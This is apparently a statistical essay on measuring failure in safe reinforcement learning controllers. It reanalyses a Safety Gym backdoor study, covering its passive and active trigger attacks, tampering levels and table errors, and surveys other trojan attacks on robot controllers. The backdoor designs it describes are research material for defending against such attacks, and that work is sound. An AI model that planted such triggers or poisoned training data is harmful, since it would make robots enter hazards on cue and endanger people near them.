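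A milder mixture has a similar effect. Suppose half of the layouts have a constant hazard of 0.01 per step and the other half 0.0001. Over 1,000 steps, the violation rate is about 55%, and the mean time to failure among the episodes that fail is about 134 steps. A single constant hazard with the same violation rate would give a mean of 435 steps. The average hazard among the surviving episodes drops from about 0.005 at the start to 0.0002 by step 500, because nearly all of the dangerous layouts have already failed. The hazard is constant within each episode, so the drop in the average doesn't mean that the robot becomes safer as it goes along.

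Researchers have disagreed about this for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard per minute of task length, where length is the time a human would need. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since withdrawn the idea, after later analyses appeared to show that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the curves in those analyses can't show whether the hazard falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curves.

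Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once, which suits simulated robots because a tester can reload a layout. In the example where 5% of layouts are dangerous, two runs of the same layout would both fail 5% of the time. If every layout were equally risky and the runs were independent, both would fail only 0.25% of the time. In less extreme cases, the method depends on further assumptions, including that repeated runs are independent.

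### Faults that need a rare or late condition

Some faults have no effect until a particular situation arises. Suppose a controller misreads one unusual arrangement of objects that appears with probability 0.0002 at each step, and the robot always enters a hazard ten steps later. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the violation rate is about 18%, and the mean time to failure among episodes that fail is about 489 steps. Failures are fairly rare and occur about halfway through the episode on average, even though the robot fails soon after the arrangement appears.

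The time to failure depends heavily on when counting starts. It is 10 steps instead of 489 when counted from the moment the condition arises. Kiourti and colleagues count from the trigger in the Atari games, so their times leave out how long the trigger takes to appear.

Failures come late when the condition that causes them can arise only late in an episode. If a robot fails in 30% of episodes, always at step 800 when its simulated battery runs low, the violation rate is 30% and the mean time to failure among failed episodes is 800 steps. If the battery runs low in 90% of episodes, the robot fails often but still late. A test that stops at 500 steps would find no violations in either case.

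### Drift towards or away from a boundary

Small steering errors can carry a robot gradually across a boundary. Suppose a robot starts between 35 and 45 cm from a wall, with all distances in that range equally likely, and drifts towards it by 0.05 cm per step. It reaches the wall between steps 700 and 900. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, it fails in every episode, after 800 steps on average, so it fails often but late. If only one episode in five has the steering error, the violation rate is 20%, but the failures still occur after 800 steps on average. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) also describes a model in which only a fraction of cases deteriorates. Its example is a disease with a malignant form that progresses steadily and a benign form that doesn't.

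When random movement is strong, a robot may hit the boundary even though the controller steers away from it. Krapivsky and Redner (2018), in *First-Passage Duality*, analyse a particle that starts at a distance ℓ from a boundary, drifts at a speed u and also moves at random, with D measuring the strength of the random motion. If the drift is towards the boundary, the particle is certain to hit it, after an average time of ℓ/u. If the drift is away from the boundary, the particle hits it with probability

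exp(−uℓ/D),

but the average time among the particles that do hit it is again ℓ/u. The whole distribution of hitting times is the same in both directions.

Take a robot 10 cm from a boundary, with random movements of about 0.7 cm per step (D = 0.25 cm² per step):

| Drift per step | Share that ever hits the boundary | Mean time among those that do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 cm towards it | 100% | 200 steps |
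| 0.05 cm away from it | 13.5% | 200 steps |
| 0.10 cm away from it | 1.8% | 100 steps |

A horizon of 1,000 steps would cut off at most about 1% of these hits. Among runs that fail, the mean time to failure is the same whether the controller steers into the boundary or away from it at the same speed. A controller that steers away twice as hard fails much less often, but its failures happen in half the time on average. Krapivsky and Redner explain that a particle drifting strongly away must hit the boundary quickly, before the drift carries it out of reach. Better control therefore removes late failures before early ones.

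The equality also holds in more than one dimension. Krapivsky and Redner prove it for a circular target on a plane, where the drift points towards or away from the target and weakens with distance, and *First passage duality in d>2* (2023) proves a version for more than two dimensions. On the plane, the average time is finite only if the drift is strong enough. With a weaker drift, a few extremely long times would dominate the average, so its value in a real test would depend mainly on the horizon. A real controller reacts to what it senses, so its drift changes from step to step. The formula is therefore only a rough guide.

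### The distance to the first hazard

How soon a controller fails depends partly on how far the robot starts from a hazard. If a robot moves at most 1 cm per step and the nearest hazard is 50 cm away, the first violation can't come before step 50. Suppose a faulty controller drives straight at the nearest hazard at full speed in 30% of episodes. On a map where that hazard is 50 cm away, the violation rate is 30% and the mean time to failure across failed episodes is 50 steps. With the same controller on a map where the hazard is 2 m away, the violation rate is still 30% but the mean is 200 steps.

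A controller that drives at half the speed also takes twice as long to reach the hazard, so its time to failure doubles even though it is no better at avoiding hazards. If the hazard is too far away to reach within the horizon, the violation rate drops to zero. Comparing times to failure across maps, or across robots with different top speeds, is therefore a poor way to tell which controller is safer.

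Several of these mechanisms can produce the same violation rate and mean time to failure. The fast controller in the race violates the constraint in 20% of runs, and its failures come after 100 steps on average. The same is true of a controller that drives into a hazard 100 steps away in one layout out of five. Individual failure times and repeated runs distinguish the two. In the race, the failure times have a standard deviation of about 100 steps, and a layout that led to a violation once will usually end at the goal when the tester runs it again. With the fixed hazard, every failure comes at step 100, and the same layouts fail every time.

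## What did the backdoor experiments in Safety Gym find?

In a backdoor study published in November 2024, Jiang and colleagues report a violation rate and a time to failure for each of 96 combinations of task, attack and amount of tampering. At the highest amount of tampering, the two measures rank the attacks identically on Push and Button and similarly on Circle, but their rankings on Goal are almost unrelated.

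### Six kinds of tampering at four levels

Jiang and colleagues trained controllers for the Point robot on the four tasks, using PPO for 10 million steps. An attacker interfered with 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of those steps. At 2%, that is up to 200,000 steps.

Four of the six attacks are new. In an active attack, the harmful behaviour starts when the attacker falsifies a sensor reading while the robot is running. In a passive attack, it starts without interference when the robot comes within 0.3 distance units of an unsafe region. Each kind has a weak version and a strong version, which also lets the attacker replace the robot's actions during training. The remaining two are baselines, a strong and a weak version of the method that Kiourti and colleagues used on Atari games. Jiang and colleagues adapted them to continuous motor commands and gave them the same trigger as the active attacks.

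The paper doesn't state the horizon of the 1,000 test episodes on each task, whether reaching the goal ended an episode, or how many times the experiments were repeated, although every result has a ± value. These are the results at level 0.02 on Goal and Push, with times in steps:

| Attack | Goal: violation rate | Goal: time to failure | Push: violation rate | Push: time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
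| Strong passive | 51.4% | 62.6 ± 3.3 | 99.4% | 90.2 ± 2.1 |
| Weak passive | 41.2% | 71.9 ± 37.9 | 83.2% | 337.4 ± 19.4 |
| Strong active | 60.0% | 79.4 ± 25.3 | 97.8% | 124.0 ± 7.5 |
| Weak active | 50.6% | 74.2 ± 5.5 | 48.4% | 584.6 ± 52.9 |
| Strong baseline | 35.6% | 51.8 ± 16.9 | 92.1% | 318.9 ± 48.8 |
| Weak baseline | 33.0% | 134.0 ± 50.5 | 47.4% | 639.2 ± 30.6 |

On Push, the lower an attack's violation rate, the longer its time to failure. But on Goal, the attack with the second-lowest violation rate has the shortest time to failure, and the attack with the highest rate has the second-longest.

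### How closely the two rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. Rank the six attacks from lowest to highest violation rate and again from shortest to longest time, and let d be the difference between an attack's two ranks. The correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

with n = 6. On Goal at level 0.02, the squared differences add up to 36, so ρ is 1 − 216/210, or about −0.03. A value of −1 means that the two measures agree completely on which attacks are worst, because a worse attack has a higher rate and a shorter time. A value near 0 means that one ranking says nothing about the other. The same calculation for all tasks and levels gives:

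| Tampering level | Goal | Circle | Push | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.60 | −0.77 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| 0.01 | −0.94 | +0.37 | −1.00 | −0.66 |
| 0.015 | +0.37 | −0.54 | −0.94 | −0.89 |
| 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.71 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Fourteen of the 16 correlations are negative, which fits Jiang and colleagues' remark that a higher violation rate mostly goes with a lower time to failure. Each correlation is based on only six attacks, so swapping the ranks of two attacks can change it a good deal. On Goal at level 0.02, four of the six times to failure are within 17 steps of each other, so their order may be largely due to chance.

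Comparing strong and weak versions of the same attack avoids some of this noise. The new attacks include 32 such pairs. The strong version has the higher violation rate in all 32 and the shorter time to failure in 26. Of the six exceptions, three are on Goal and three on Circle.

More tampering doesn't always worsen both measures. Under the strong passive attack on Goal, the violation rate rises from 28.9% at tampering level 0.005 to 51.4% at level 0.02, while the time to failure stays between 63 and 77 steps. For the strong active attack, the last increase in tampering raises the violation rate from 48.6% to 60.0% but also lengthens the time to failure from 51.3 to 79.4 steps.

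### The paper's own example, and a clearer one

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the disagreement by writing that the strong passive attack has a violation rate of 60.0% at level 0.02, while the weak active attack has a lower rate and a lower time to failure. In their table, 60.0% is the rate for the strong active attack on Goal. The strong passive attack has a rate of 51.4% and a time to failure of 62.6 steps, so it is worse than the weak active attack on both measures, and the comparison doesn't show a disagreement. The same error appears in their journal proof.

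The example barely works even with the right attack substituted. The strong active attack takes 79.4 steps on average and the weak active one takes 74.2. This difference of about 5 steps is small compared with the ± 25.3 on the strong attack's average.

The strong baseline on Goal is a clearer case. It breaks the constraint in 35.6% of episodes, well below the strong active attack's 60.0%, yet its average time to failure of 51.8 steps is the shortest of the six. It therefore ranks as the most dangerous attack by time to failure but fifth by violation rate.

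However, some of those violations may have nothing to do with the attack. Jiang and colleagues also tested the active attacks and the baselines without the trigger:

| Attack at level 0.02 | Goal, no trigger | Goal, with trigger | Push, no trigger | Push, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong active | 13.0% | 60.0% | 26.8% | 97.8% |
| Weak active | 11.3% | 50.6% | 24.2% | 48.4% |
| Strong baseline | 16.6% | 35.6% | 84.4% | 92.1% |
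| Weak baseline | 21.8% | 33.0% | 27.8% | 47.4% |

On Goal, the strong baseline's violation rate is almost half as high without the trigger as with it. On Push, the controller is so damaged that it breaks the constraint in 84.4% of episodes even without the trigger. On Circle, the trigger raises the violation rate only from 9.2% to 9.6%.

The paper doesn't report times to failure for these tests without the trigger, or for an untampered controller, so we can't tell whether the strong baseline's short time on Goal comes from the backdoor or from ordinary failures that happen early anyway. Kiourti and colleagues made this comparison in Breakout. Without the trigger, their attacked controllers lasted 621 to 741 screens on average, close to the normal controller's 613. With the trigger, they lasted 20 to 26, so the trigger clearly caused the drop.

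### Safe episodes may be included in the Push averages

The perfect agreement on Push may simply reflect how the times were averaged. The Goal times are averages over failing episodes only, but the Push times appear to include safe episodes too.

If safe episodes count as 1,000 steps, the limit in Safety-Gymnasium's *Push*, the average time to failure must be at least 1,000 × (1 − p), where p is the violation rate. All 24 Push figures meet this minimum. For example, the weak baseline at level 0.005 has a violation rate of 20.2%, so its average must be at least 798 steps, and the reported figure is 895.1. If that figure averaged only the failed episodes, the robot would have to fail almost only near the end of an episode. That seems unlikely, although the robot does have to reach the box before it starts pushing.

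Jiang and colleagues give one definition for all four tasks, so this is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, subtracting the safe episodes gives the mean over failures:

M = [R − 1,000(1 − p)] / p,

where R is the reported time. At level 0.02, the results are about 85 steps for the strong passive attack, 104 for the strong active, 142 for the weak active, 204 for the weak passive, 239 for the weak baseline and 261 for the strong baseline. The rank correlation with the violation rate weakens from −1 to −0.6. The strong baseline, third by violation rate, becomes the slowest of the six.

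The same explanation doesn't work for Circle. Six of its 24 figures are too low to be averages that count safe episodes as 500 steps, the limit in Safety-Gymnasium. Assuming a shorter limit doesn't explain them, because one reported time is 480.2 steps and the limit can't be below that. Button also has figures that are too low, including the strong passive attack's 80.7 steps at a violation rate of 90.4%.

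### The same violation rate on different tasks

The task affects time to failure at least as much as the attack does. Every Goal figure lies between 51 and 210 steps, and every Circle figure lies between 335 and 481. For attacks with a violation rate close to 50%, the times are:

| Task | Attack and tampering level | Violation rate | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Weak active, 0.02 | 50.6% | 74.2 |
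| Button | Strong passive, 0.005 | 48.2% | 179.5 |
| Circle | Strong active, 0.02 | 49.6% | 392.4 |
| Push | Weak active, 0.02 | 48.4% | 584.6 |

The Push figure would be about 142 if the reported average includes safe episodes. The gap between Goal and Circle is harder to explain this way, because even if the Circle average counts safe episodes as 500 steps, its mean over failures would still be about 283, nearly four times the Goal figure.

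The different layouts and constraints of the two tasks could explain this gap. Circle failures are late even for a 500-step episode. If the hazard were constant, a violation rate of 49.6% would give a mean time to failure of about 222 steps among failed episodes, but the reported mean is 392. The paper doesn't include individual failure times, which could show whether these robots fail mostly towards the end of the episode.

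A time to failure of 100 steps would therefore be slow for an attack on Goal and extraordinarily fast for one on Circle.

### Repeated entries in the table

Several baseline times appear in both the Goal and the Button columns:

| Baseline and tampering level | Goal | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, 0.005 | 209.1 ± 20.9 | 190.1 ± 19.7 |
| Strong, 0.01 | 190.1 ± 19.7 | 209.1 ± 20.9 |
| Weak, 0.005 | 191.7 ± 14.6 | 191.6 ± 14.6 |
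| Weak, 0.01 | 186.5 ± 10.4 | 186.5 ± 10.4 |

The two strong-baseline results are identical but in the opposite order, and the weak-baseline results match exactly at one level and to within 0.1 at the other. Separate experiments on different tasks are unlikely to produce this by chance, especially since the corresponding violation rates differ, so a copying error is the most likely explanation.

The repeated numbers probably belong to Button, where the strong baseline takes a similar 186.2 steps at level 0.015. On Goal, its time drops abruptly from 190.1 steps at level 0.01 to 73.0 at level 0.015. If the repeated numbers do belong to Button, the true Goal times for the baselines at the two lowest levels are missing, and the Goal correlations of −0.60 and −0.94 are unreliable. Without the baselines, the correlation among the four new attacks is −0.8 at both levels. The figures at level 0.02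 contain no such repeats.

### Were the attacks simply not built for speed?

Jiang and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that their attacks are "not designed for fast violation". No part of the attack explicitly minimizes the number of steps, but training still favours a fast violation once the trigger is present. The tampered reward includes a bonus for breaking the constraint, and the training algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so a bonus that arrives after 100 steps is worth only about 37% of an immediate one.

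The explanation also doesn't account for the strong baseline. Nobody designed that attack for speed either, and it is the fastest on Goal.

A race between the goal and a violation could produce the same pattern. If an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal and both hazards are constant, the violation hazard is v = p/M and the goal hazard is g = (1 − p)/M. At level 0.02 on Goal, this gives:

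| Attack | Violation hazard per step | Goal hazard per step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong passive | 0.0082 | 0.0078 |
| Strong active | 0.0076 | 0.0050 |
| Strong baseline | 0.0069 | 0.0124 |
| Weak active | 0.0068 | 0.0067 |
| Weak passive | 0.0057 | 0.0082 |
| Weak baseline | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

On this reading, the robot is slightly less likely to fail at any given step under the strong baseline than under the strong active attack, and about two and a half times as likely to reach the goal. An episode that doesn't fail early therefore usually ends in success, so the failures that do occur come sooner. This would explain both the baseline's low violation rate and its short time to failure without any difference in attack design.

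The estimates are rough. A robot can't hit a hazard until it has driven to one, so the hazard rate for violations can't be constant from the first step. The paper also doesn't report when the testers switched on the trigger in the active attacks. We also don't know whether reaching the goal ended the episodes. It did in Jiang and colleagues' study of observation attacks, but by default Safety-Gymnasium lets a Goal episode continue. If these episodes continued to step 1,000, the strong baseline's failures must cluster near the start, because a constant hazard rate that produced the same violation rate would give a mean time to failure of about 464 steps.

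The share of episodes that reached the goal, and how long those episodes took, would show whether a race between reaching the goal and failing explains the disagreement. In such a race with constant hazards, the strong baseline's successful episodes would last about 52 steps on average, the same as its failures. A race is a less natural explanation on Circle, where the robot has no destination.

### What changes when safe episodes count

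The restricted mean can be calculated from the published figures if we assume a horizon and count every safe episode, including one that reached the goal, as surviving to the end. With a horizon of 1,000 steps on Goal, and 500 on Circle, the results at level 0.02 are:

| Attack | Goal: violation rate | Goal: restricted mean | Circle: violation rate | Circle: restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
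| Strong active | 60.0% | 448 | 49.6% | 447 |
| Strong passive | 51.4% | 518 | 36.8% | 439 |
| Weak active | 50.6% | 532 | 40.8% | 440 |
| Weak passive | 41.2% | 618 | 28.8% | 476 |
| Strong baseline | 35.6% | 662 | 9.6% | 495 |
| Weak baseline | 33.0% | 714 | 10.8% | 495 |

On Goal, the restricted mean ranks the attacks in exactly the same order as the violation rate. The strong baseline, which had the shortest time to failure, now has the second-longest. To see why, write the restricted mean as

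R = H − p(H − M).

Each failing episode loses the H − M steps after the violation. On Goal, M is between 52 and 134 steps, so a failing episode loses between 866 and 948. These losses differ by less than 10%, while the violation rates range from 33% to 60%, so the restricted mean depends almost entirely on the violation rate.

The assumed horizon hardly affects how the attacks rank on Goal. For any horizon above about 200 steps, the restricted mean ranks them in the same order as the violation rate. The strong baseline would look worse than the strong active attack only if the horizon were below 120 steps, but the table also reports a Goal time of 155.8 steps, so the horizon cannot be that short.

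Circle is different because its failures come late. Failing episodes end about 108 steps early under the strong active attack and 164 steps early under the strong passive one. The strong passive attack therefore has a slightly lower restricted mean, even though it causes fewer failures. The three lowest restricted means are nearly tied, within about 7 steps of each other, but the result shows that timing can matter when failures come near the horizon.

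### Later backdoor studies

Jiang and colleagues reported times to failure only for their main PPO controllers. They repeated the attacks with two other training algorithms, TD3 and SAC, and with larger networks, but gave only violation rates for those. Later researchers have mostly used other measures.

In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into controllers for three simulated robots on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task. They measured average reward and episode cost over 100 episodes. An attack counts as effective if the trigger raises the average cost above the limit of 25. For one controller for the Point robot, the cost rose from 22.9 to 55.2. An average cost doesn't show how many episodes had a violation or when the first violation occurred.

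Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues attacked simpler controllers in *BADControl*, with a few parameters that engineers tune from data. In simulated cruise control, another car speeds up and slows down in a particular rhythm to make the victim crash. The victim crashed in 100% of tests with the stronger manoeuvres and never crashed without the backdoor. *BADControl* reports no average time to the crash, but in the one example it describes in detail, the crash comes more than 12 seconds after the manoeuvre begins.

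Burbano and colleagues also tried to find the backdoor with Acero, a program that searches for dangerous driving manoeuvres. At each step, Acero picks the action that gives the shortest time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It found one crash in 30 runs against one type of controller and none in 30 against the other. They explain that Acero missed the manoeuvre that reliably causes a crash because that manoeuvre has to lengthen the time to collision before shortening it.

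Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, counted how often a backdoor made real industrial robot arms commit the intended mistake, such as dropping a screw. It did so in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs, depending on the robot and the task. They don't report times to failure, but these would be a poor measure of the attack's strength, because the robot drops the object while lifting it, so the task largely determines when it fails.

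A trigger tied to a location raises a similar problem. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, simulated a shop robot whose backdoor activates inside a 20 × 20 cm area at its charging station. The robot's time to failure, counted from the start of a run, would mainly reflect how long it works before it needs to recharge.

Two other studies come closer to reporting both measures, but neither tests a backdoor in a safe controller. *UNIDOOR* (2025) covers six ordinary control tasks without a separate safety constraint. In one task, keeping the backdoor active cut the average run to 10 to 11 steps, and in several others it caused failure in 100% of runs.

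*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports both the violation rate and the time to failure for a safe controller under an observation attack. A small real vehicle drove 300-step segments of an indoor track while the attack slightly altered its processed sensor data. The vehicle left the track in 17 of 19 segments, with a median survival of 93 steps. It never left the track in 20 segments without an attack, or in five with random disturbances of the same size. If the median covers all 19 segments, it is the tenth-shortest time, so it doesn't depend on how much longer the vehicle would have stayed on the track in the two segments it completed.

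## How certain is a reported difference in time to failure?

At the highest tampering level on Goal, failures came after 79.4 ± 25.3 steps under the strong active attack and 74.2 ± 5.5 under the weak active one. This gap of 5.2 steps may be real or due to chance, depending on what the ± means. Jiang and colleagues call it a standard deviation but don't specify whether it is taken over individual episodes, repeated batches of episodes or separately trained controllers.

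### What a ± can mean

Suppose n episodes fail, with first-violation times T₁ to Tₙ and mean M. A tester may also repeat the whole experiment k times, with new episodes or newly trained controllers, and get a mean M_j from each repeat. The ± could then be any of these:

- The standard deviation over episodes, s = √[Σ(T_i − M)² / (n − 1)], measures how far single failures lie from the average. More testing doesn't shrink it.
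- The standard deviation over repeats, s_r = √[Σ(M_j − M̄)² / (k − 1)], where M̄ is the average of the M_j, measures how much the average varies from one repeat to the next.
- The standard error, s/√n or s_r/√k, measures how precisely the test has pinned down the average.
- A 95% confidence interval is M̄ ± t × s_r/√k, where t is 2.78 for five repeats and approaches 1.96 for many.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the last two formulas for scores from controllers trained with different seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator), and it calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote".

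*Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that many people mistake the standard error for the spread of the data. The range within one standard error of the mean is a 68% confidence interval in large samples, but only a 58% interval with three measurements. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, notes that clinical articles mostly report the standard deviation, while basic science papers mostly report the standard error.

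NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its checklist to state whether their error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. *Fuz-RL* (2026), a safe reinforcement learning paper, states in its checklist that it used 10 episodes with 10 seeds and reports standard deviations. It is still unclear whether the deviation is over 10 averages or 100 episodes.

### The same gap under four readings

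The two attacks caused about 600 and 506 failures in 1,000 episodes each. The standard error of a gap between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the gap of 5.2 steps, this gives:

| If the ± is | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| standard deviation over episodes | 1.1 steps | 4.9 |
| standard deviation over five repeats | 11.6 steps | 0.45 |
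| standard error | 25.9 steps | 0.20 |
| half-width of a 95% interval, with t = 1.96 | 13.2 steps | 0.39 |

On the first reading, chance in the choice of episodes almost certainly can't explain the gap. On the other three, the data provide no evidence of a difference. With five repeats, a 95% interval would range from the strong attack being 26 steps faster to 36 steps slower. A gap of this size would need about 100 repeats of each attack to reach two standard errors.

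The violation rates are evidence for which reading is right. The strong active attack has a rate of 60.0% ± 5.1%. Each episode either has a violation or doesn't, so the standard deviation over episodes would be √(0.6 × 0.4), or 49 percentage points. The standard error over 1,000 episodes would be 1.5 points, and the half-width of a 95% interval would be 3.0. The reported 5.1 matches none of these, so it must describe some other spread. This is unlikely to be a fluke, because 22 of the 24 rates at this tampering level have a ± larger than their standard error over 1,000 episodes. One exception is the weak active attack, whose ± 1.3 is slightly below its standard error of 1.6.

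If the ± on the times is the same kind as the ± on the rates, it is a spread over repeats. The Push results support this. In Push, the strong passive attack caused failures in 99.4% of episodes, after 90.2 ± 2.1 steps. If the ± 2.1 were a spread over episodes, most failures would come within two or three steps of step 90, which seems unlikely if the layout changes between episodes.

So the gap between 79.4 and 74.2 steps probably isn't evidence that the weak attack is faster. We also don't know what was repeated to get the ± values. At a rate of 60%, ten batches of 100 episodes from a single controller would give a spread of about 4.9 points by chance, close to the printed 5.1. If the ± came from batches like these, it would not show how much the results would change if the attacker retrained the controller.

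### When the standard deviation exceeds the mean

At the lowest tampering level, the strong active attack on Goal took 155.8 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 184.5. Times can't be negative, so a symmetric distribution with this mean would lie between 0 and about 312 steps, and its standard deviation could be at most 155.8. The reported standard deviation is larger, so the times must be skewed, with many short values and a few very long ones.

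First-violation times are often skewed right because they can't be shorter than one step but can be hundreds of steps longer than average. If the hazard is constant and nearly every episode fails well before the horizon, the standard deviation is about equal to the mean, and the median is about 69% of the mean. A mixture of dangerous and easy layouts skews the times further. The skew disappears when failures are rare and the hazard is constant, because the failures are then spread evenly over the episode.

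If the ± is a spread over repeats, a single unusual repeat could explain its size. For example, four repeats averaging 73 steps and one averaging 486 would give almost exactly 155.8 ± 184.5. No repeat would then be near the mean, and the typical time would be 73 steps, close to the 71.8 and 80.0 steps of the two passive attacks on Goal at that level.

One remedy is to work with logarithms. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* gives the example of an inflammation score of 1.69 ± 2.00, which has nearly the same ratio of standard deviation to mean as the attack's times to failure. Two standard deviations either side of the mean gives a range from −2.31 to 5.7. If the logarithms are normally distributed, the 95% range is 0.17 to 7.1. If the logarithms of the attack's times are also normally distributed, the same calculation gives a median of about 100 steps and a range from 15 to 650.

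Quantiles don't require this assumption. In the ten-episode example, the failures at steps 40, 60 and 200 have a mean of 100 but a median of 60. We can also take quantiles over all ten episodes, which can be read from the curve F(t): 10% had failed by step 40, 20% by step 60 and 30% by step 200. The median over all episodes lies beyond the horizon, because only 30% failed. Unlike the mean over failures, these quantiles can't get worse when an engineer prevents a failure.

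### Safer controllers leave fewer failures to average

The standard error of the mean over failures depends on the number of failures, not the number of episodes. If a share p of N episodes fails, the standard error is s/√(pN). This table assumes a constant hazard, a horizon of 1,000 steps and 1,000 episodes of one controller:

| Violation rate | Failing episodes | Standard error of the rate | Of the mean over failures | Of the restricted mean |
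|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 632 | 1.5 points | 11 steps | 11 steps |
| 9.5% | 95 | 0.9 points | 30 steps | 5.5 steps |
| 1.0% | 10 | 0.3 points | 92 steps | 1.8 steps |

As the controller gets safer, the rate and the restricted mean become more precise, while the mean over failures becomes less precise. The true mean over failures differs by less than eight steps between the last two rows, so 1,000 episodes are far too few to detect the difference. Nodari's average of 18 steps came from one failure in 10,000 episodes, and a standard error can't be calculated from one value.

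If no episode fails, the mean time to failure over failed episodes is undefined, but the violation rate still has a useful confidence interval. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval for such rates because the usual formula gives an interval of zero width when every outcome is the same. For 0 failures in 1,000 episodes, the 95% Wilson interval is 0 to 0.38%.

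The mean over failures also compares different episodes, because each controller's mean includes only the episodes where that controller failed. A larger test doesn't solve this problem. In the ten-episode example, the mean halved when the engineer prevented one failure, although the two controllers' times were identical in the two layouts where both failed.

Cancer researchers have the same difficulty with the duration of a response to treatment, which they usually analyse only in patients who respond. *Comparison of Duration of Response vs Conventional Response Rates and Progression-Free Survival* proposes a restricted mean that includes non-responders. In simulated early-stage trials of treatments that differed in overall survival, this mean detected a difference more often than the response rate or the time to progression.

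Both controllers also need to be tested from the same starting layouts. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared two shirt-folding controllers that succeeded in 72% and 80% of attempts. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from another, so testing them from different positions could have produced a large false difference. In simulation, a tester can run both controllers on identical layouts and compare min(T, H), the failure-free time up to the horizon H, for each layout.

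Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend reporting counts alongside percentages. Two pancake-flipping controllers succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts, which left an 11% probability that the second was actually better. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, that probability would be close to zero.

### Resampling controllers, then episodes

Training the same controller twice with different seeds gives two controllers, and one may fail much sooner than the other. Thousands of episodes with one of them can't reveal this. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) divides the variance of an average into three parts. For m trained controllers, K layouts for each and N episodes on each layout, it is

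σ²_controller/m + σ²_layout/(mK) + σ²_episode/(mKN).

Suppose the average time to failure has a standard deviation of 25 steps across controllers, and individual failure times have a standard deviation of 100 steps within each controller. With five controllers and 200 failures from each, the standard error of the overall average is √(625/5 + 10,000/1,000), or 11.6 steps. Treating all 1,000 failures as independent would wrongly give 3.3 steps. Doubling the failures per controller reduces the standard error only from 11.6 to 11.4 steps, but spreading the original 1,000 failures over ten controllers reduces it to 8.5.

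A bootstrap takes both sources of variation into account by drawing new samples from the data over and over. To compare attacks A and B, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Train several controllers under each attack and test them all on the same kinds of layout up to the same horizon. For every episode, record the controller, the layout, the last step observed and how the episode ended.
2. Draw as many controllers as there are under A, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for B.
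3. Within each drawn controller, draw its episodes in the same way.
4. Calculate the restricted mean for A and for B, and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

If A and B share exact layouts, step 3 should draw layouts and keep the matching episodes together.

D'Oro and colleagues simulated tests of AI agents that operate phone apps, and found that how often a 95% interval contained the true score depended on which levels they resampled. The interval contained it 17% of the time when they resampled only the repeated attempts at each task, 56% when they also resampled the app settings, and 95% when they resampled the tasks as well.

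The bootstrap works poorly with few controllers. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) resamples three seeds and then test items, and acknowledges that the coverage is only approximate. Resampling three seeds gives only ten possible combinations, and one draw in nine consists of the same seed three times. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrap intervals often miss the true value with few seeds. It recommends at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and task, which is more than most laboratories can train. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default but allows the t-interval where the data suit it, because the bootstrap usually needs more data. With five controllers, a t-interval on their five restricted means is a reasonable fallback.

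A confidence interval for the restricted mean can extend past the horizon. The ten-episode example has a restricted mean of 730 steps with a standard error of 138, so the t-interval is 418 to 1,042 steps, although no episode can contribute more than 1,000. Resampling the episodes gives an interval of about 458 to 1,000. Both intervals are more than 500 steps wide, so ten episodes give only a very imprecise estimate.

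When some episodes end early for unrelated reasons, Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of the Kaplan-Meier survival estimate:

Ŝ(t) × √[Σ d_j / (n_j(n_j − d_j))],

where d_j episodes fail at step t_j out of n_j still at risk. For the ten episodes, it gives 14.5 percentage points at the horizon, or 16.4 if the two software crashes occur. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses this formula for language-model agents that must wait for a reward. It assumes independent episodes, so it doesn't cover differences between trained controllers.

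### The log-rank test and crossing curves

The log-rank test checks whether two groups have the same hazard throughout. At each step j with a violation, it compares the number of failures in group A with the number expected if the hazards were equal, d_j × n_Aj/n_j. Here d_j is the number of failures in both groups combined, n_Aj is the number of A's episodes still at risk, and n_j is the number still at risk in both groups. The test adds up the differences over all these steps and divides the total by its standard deviation.

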